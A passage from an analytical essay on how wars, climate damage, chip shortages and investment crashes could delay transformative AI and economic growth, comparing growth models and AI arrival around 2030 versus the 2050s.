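World growth of 10% could come almost entirely from a few countries with most of the chips and data centres. A country still growing by 2% a year would need more than five years to recover from a 10% loss, however fast the United States grew. Most of the countries where warming will do the greatest damage are poor and have few data centres.

AI could also take away poor countries' usual way of catching up. According to Halstead, income per person grew by more than 5% a year in Vietnam and Ethiopia between 2000 and the pandemic, and by more than 4% in India and Bangladesh. Halstead credits policy for differences in growth between countries and sees little sign that a hot climate prevents fast growth. But much of the growth in countries like Vietnam and Bangladesh came from factories that hired cheap labour. In Trammell and Korinek's model, the share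 of income that goes to workers falls towards zero once machines can replace them, though wages may rise or fall. A poor country that depends mainly on its workers could then have less to sell while its climate became harder to live in.

Rich countries could easily afford to help, since one percent of a world economy ten times as large as today's would equal a tenth of current world output. Growth models can't predict whether they would help, because that depends on politics.

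### A delay to output and a delay to AI

A shock can slow AI and the economy by very different amounts. The war with Iran lowered world output without visibly delaying AI, and Halstead calls climate change "a weak lever on AI progress". A fire or missile strike at ASML's main plant would barely affect world GDP, but it could delay new chip factories everywhere.

How much a chip shortage would delay AI depends on what chips contribute to research. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, studied the time horizon, meaning the length of a software task, in human working time, that AI completes half the time. In their model, AI improves through larger training runs and better algorithms, and researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also need chips. Both sources of progress therefore slow together:

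growth of time horizon = constant × growth of computing power

If the growth of computing power halves, so does the growth of the time horizon. In a partial test on models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, the time horizon rose fairly steadily with training compute. Applied to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, the equation gives 2033 instead of 2029 for the arrival of AI that can do month-long tasks. If the AI has to succeed 80% of the time instead of half, the delay is seven years.

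*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses a model in which chips matter less. The pace of progress depends on the square root of research compute, so four times as many chips only double it. Progress also continues if computing power stops growing, whereas in Whitfill and colleagues' model it eventually stops.

The two models give very different delays for a war over Taiwan. If the supply of new chips fell to a fifth of its prewar level for three years, computing power would end up 30 months behind its old path. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, AI would also end up about 30 months behind. In the square-root model, with a constant share of chips going to research, AI would be just under a year behind when the shortage ended, and the gap would keep widening for as long as computing power stayed below its old path.

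Recent progress fits the second model better. The evaluator METR reported in November 2026 that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*). They doubled every seven months in the 2019 to 2025 data that Whitfill and colleagues used. Yet Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) shows growth in chip sales slowing from about sixfold a year in 2023 to 2.5-fold since 2024. This isn't decisive, because the leading companies may have increased their own research computing faster. A three-year shortage seems most likely to cause a delay of one to two years.

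### A transition around 2030 or in the 2050s

The table compares a world where transformative AI arrives around 2030 with one where it arrives around 2055. The lower chances of war assume a steady risk of 1% a year, and the higher ones assume 3% a year for ten years and 0.3% a year after that.

| | AI arrives around 2030 | AI arrives around 2055 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a great-power war first | 4 to 11% | 25 to 30% |
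| Warming by then | About 1.5 °C | About 2.1 °C |
| Output lost to warming, by the DICE function | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| Where factories make advanced chips | Mostly Taiwan | Probably several regions |

If AI is due in 2030 rather than 2055, a war is less likely to start before it arrives, but one that did would set AI back more. A war in 2028 that cut chip supply for three years could delay AI's arrival from 2030 to 2031 or 2032. The same war would hardly affect an arrival in 2055, which is more exposed to a war in the early 2050s.

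A shock during the transition could be very costly even if the delay were short. At 30% growth, an economy that is one year late produces 23% less that year than it otherwise would have. Employers might also have dismissed workers before they had enough chips to replace them. The risk of a preventive war would also be highest around this time.

After the transition, people would depend on data centres and power grids for most of what they consumed, so attacks on these could stop production immediately. But robots could rebuild much faster than people can, as long as some chip factories and power plants survived.

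### Which date looks likelier?

AI that can do most computer work seems more likely to arrive around 2030 than in the 2050s. According to METR, public models can now complete tasks that take people up to 27 hours, with a 50% success rate. At the recent pace, they would reach tasks that take a month of work, about 167 hours, in the second half of 2027 and a year of work in late 2028. The trend could slow, and most employers need a success rate above 50%. But even a slower trend would bring new abilities before the 2050s, unless progress stopped suddenly and for a very long time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that prediction markets and models based on computing power put the arrival of AGI in the 2030s.

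Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) summarises Jones's view that AI's abilities will keep growing very fast but add only modestly to economic growth in the medium term. Jones points out that electricity and computers each took about 50 years to transform the economy, and that American income per person has grown about 2% a year for 150 years through one great invention after another. AI might only keep that rate from falling. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more radiologists than before and they earn more, because they do much besides reading scans.

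This argument is strongest for physical work and for jobs that depend on trust. Jones and Tonetti's examples are rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. The argument is weaker for research, where AI needs fewer people's permission and could help design robots that remove other weak links. Transformative AI, as defined here, has to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, so it could plausibly not arrive until the late 2030s or the 2040s even if AI masters most computer work by 2030.

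A major war in the next ten years would therefore probably come when AI is very capable but growth is fairly ordinary, so estimates of the delay to output in that period should assume 2.5 to 3.5% growth. The much shorter delays at 10 or 30% growth might apply by the 2050s, but that is too uncertain to rely on.

### Could a delay become stagnation?

So far the shocks have only postponed AI and growth. Trammell and Korinek give a reason to expect this, which is that as long as people can build, at some cost, machines that do all work, rising wages will eventually make those machines worth buying. Suppose that each year wages grow by 2% and the cost of a machine worker falls by 20%. A shock that lowered wages by 10% would postpone the switch to machines by only about five months. But if wages stopped rising and machines stopped getting cheaper, the switch might never come.

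A crash in investment could slow AI for a long time even if no factory were hit. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, if a crash cut the growth of computing power from 2.5-fold to 1.25-fold a year, the next ten years would bring only as much progress as 2.4 years did before. AI would then be more than seven years behind where it would otherwise have been, and the delay would keep growing until investment recovered. Investment probably would recover if AI was already profitable, since companies with money could buy data centres cheaply from those that had failed.

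Debt could make governments slower to help. A government that owes 150% of GDP at 4% interest, in an economy growing by 2.5%, needs a surplus before interest of 2.25% of GDP to keep its debt from growing faster than the economy. That money can't go to chip factories or schools. Fast growth would shrink old fixed-rate debts relative to GDP, but new loans would cost more, because interest rates in Trammell and Korinek's model rise to match the return on machines.

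Broken institutions are a more serious danger. Courts and free media often weaken after wars, and a government that took control of chips during a war might keep that control afterwards. Growth in that country could then stay low for decades, as it has after some civil wars. The whole world would stagnate only if nearly every country capable of advanced research failed or gave up at once. A large nuclear war or a lasting worldwide ban on AI could cause that. Most other wars would leave scientific papers, designs and copies of AI models intact somewhere.

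Halstead argues that long-run growth depends mainly on fertility and AI, and much less on climate change. In the growth model behind this argument, new ideas become harder to find, so technology keeps improving at a steady rate only if the number of researchers keeps growing. Using an estimate from American data, Trammell and Korinek calculate that population growth of 1% a year supports technological progress of only about 0.33% a year in the long run. If the population stops growing and machines can't do research, progress gradually fades. A long enough delay to AI could therefore leave fewer people to develop it. But by the OECD's figures, the working-age population keeps adding to world growth until the early 2080s, so a war that postponed AI from 2035 to 2045 would still leave decades to develop it.
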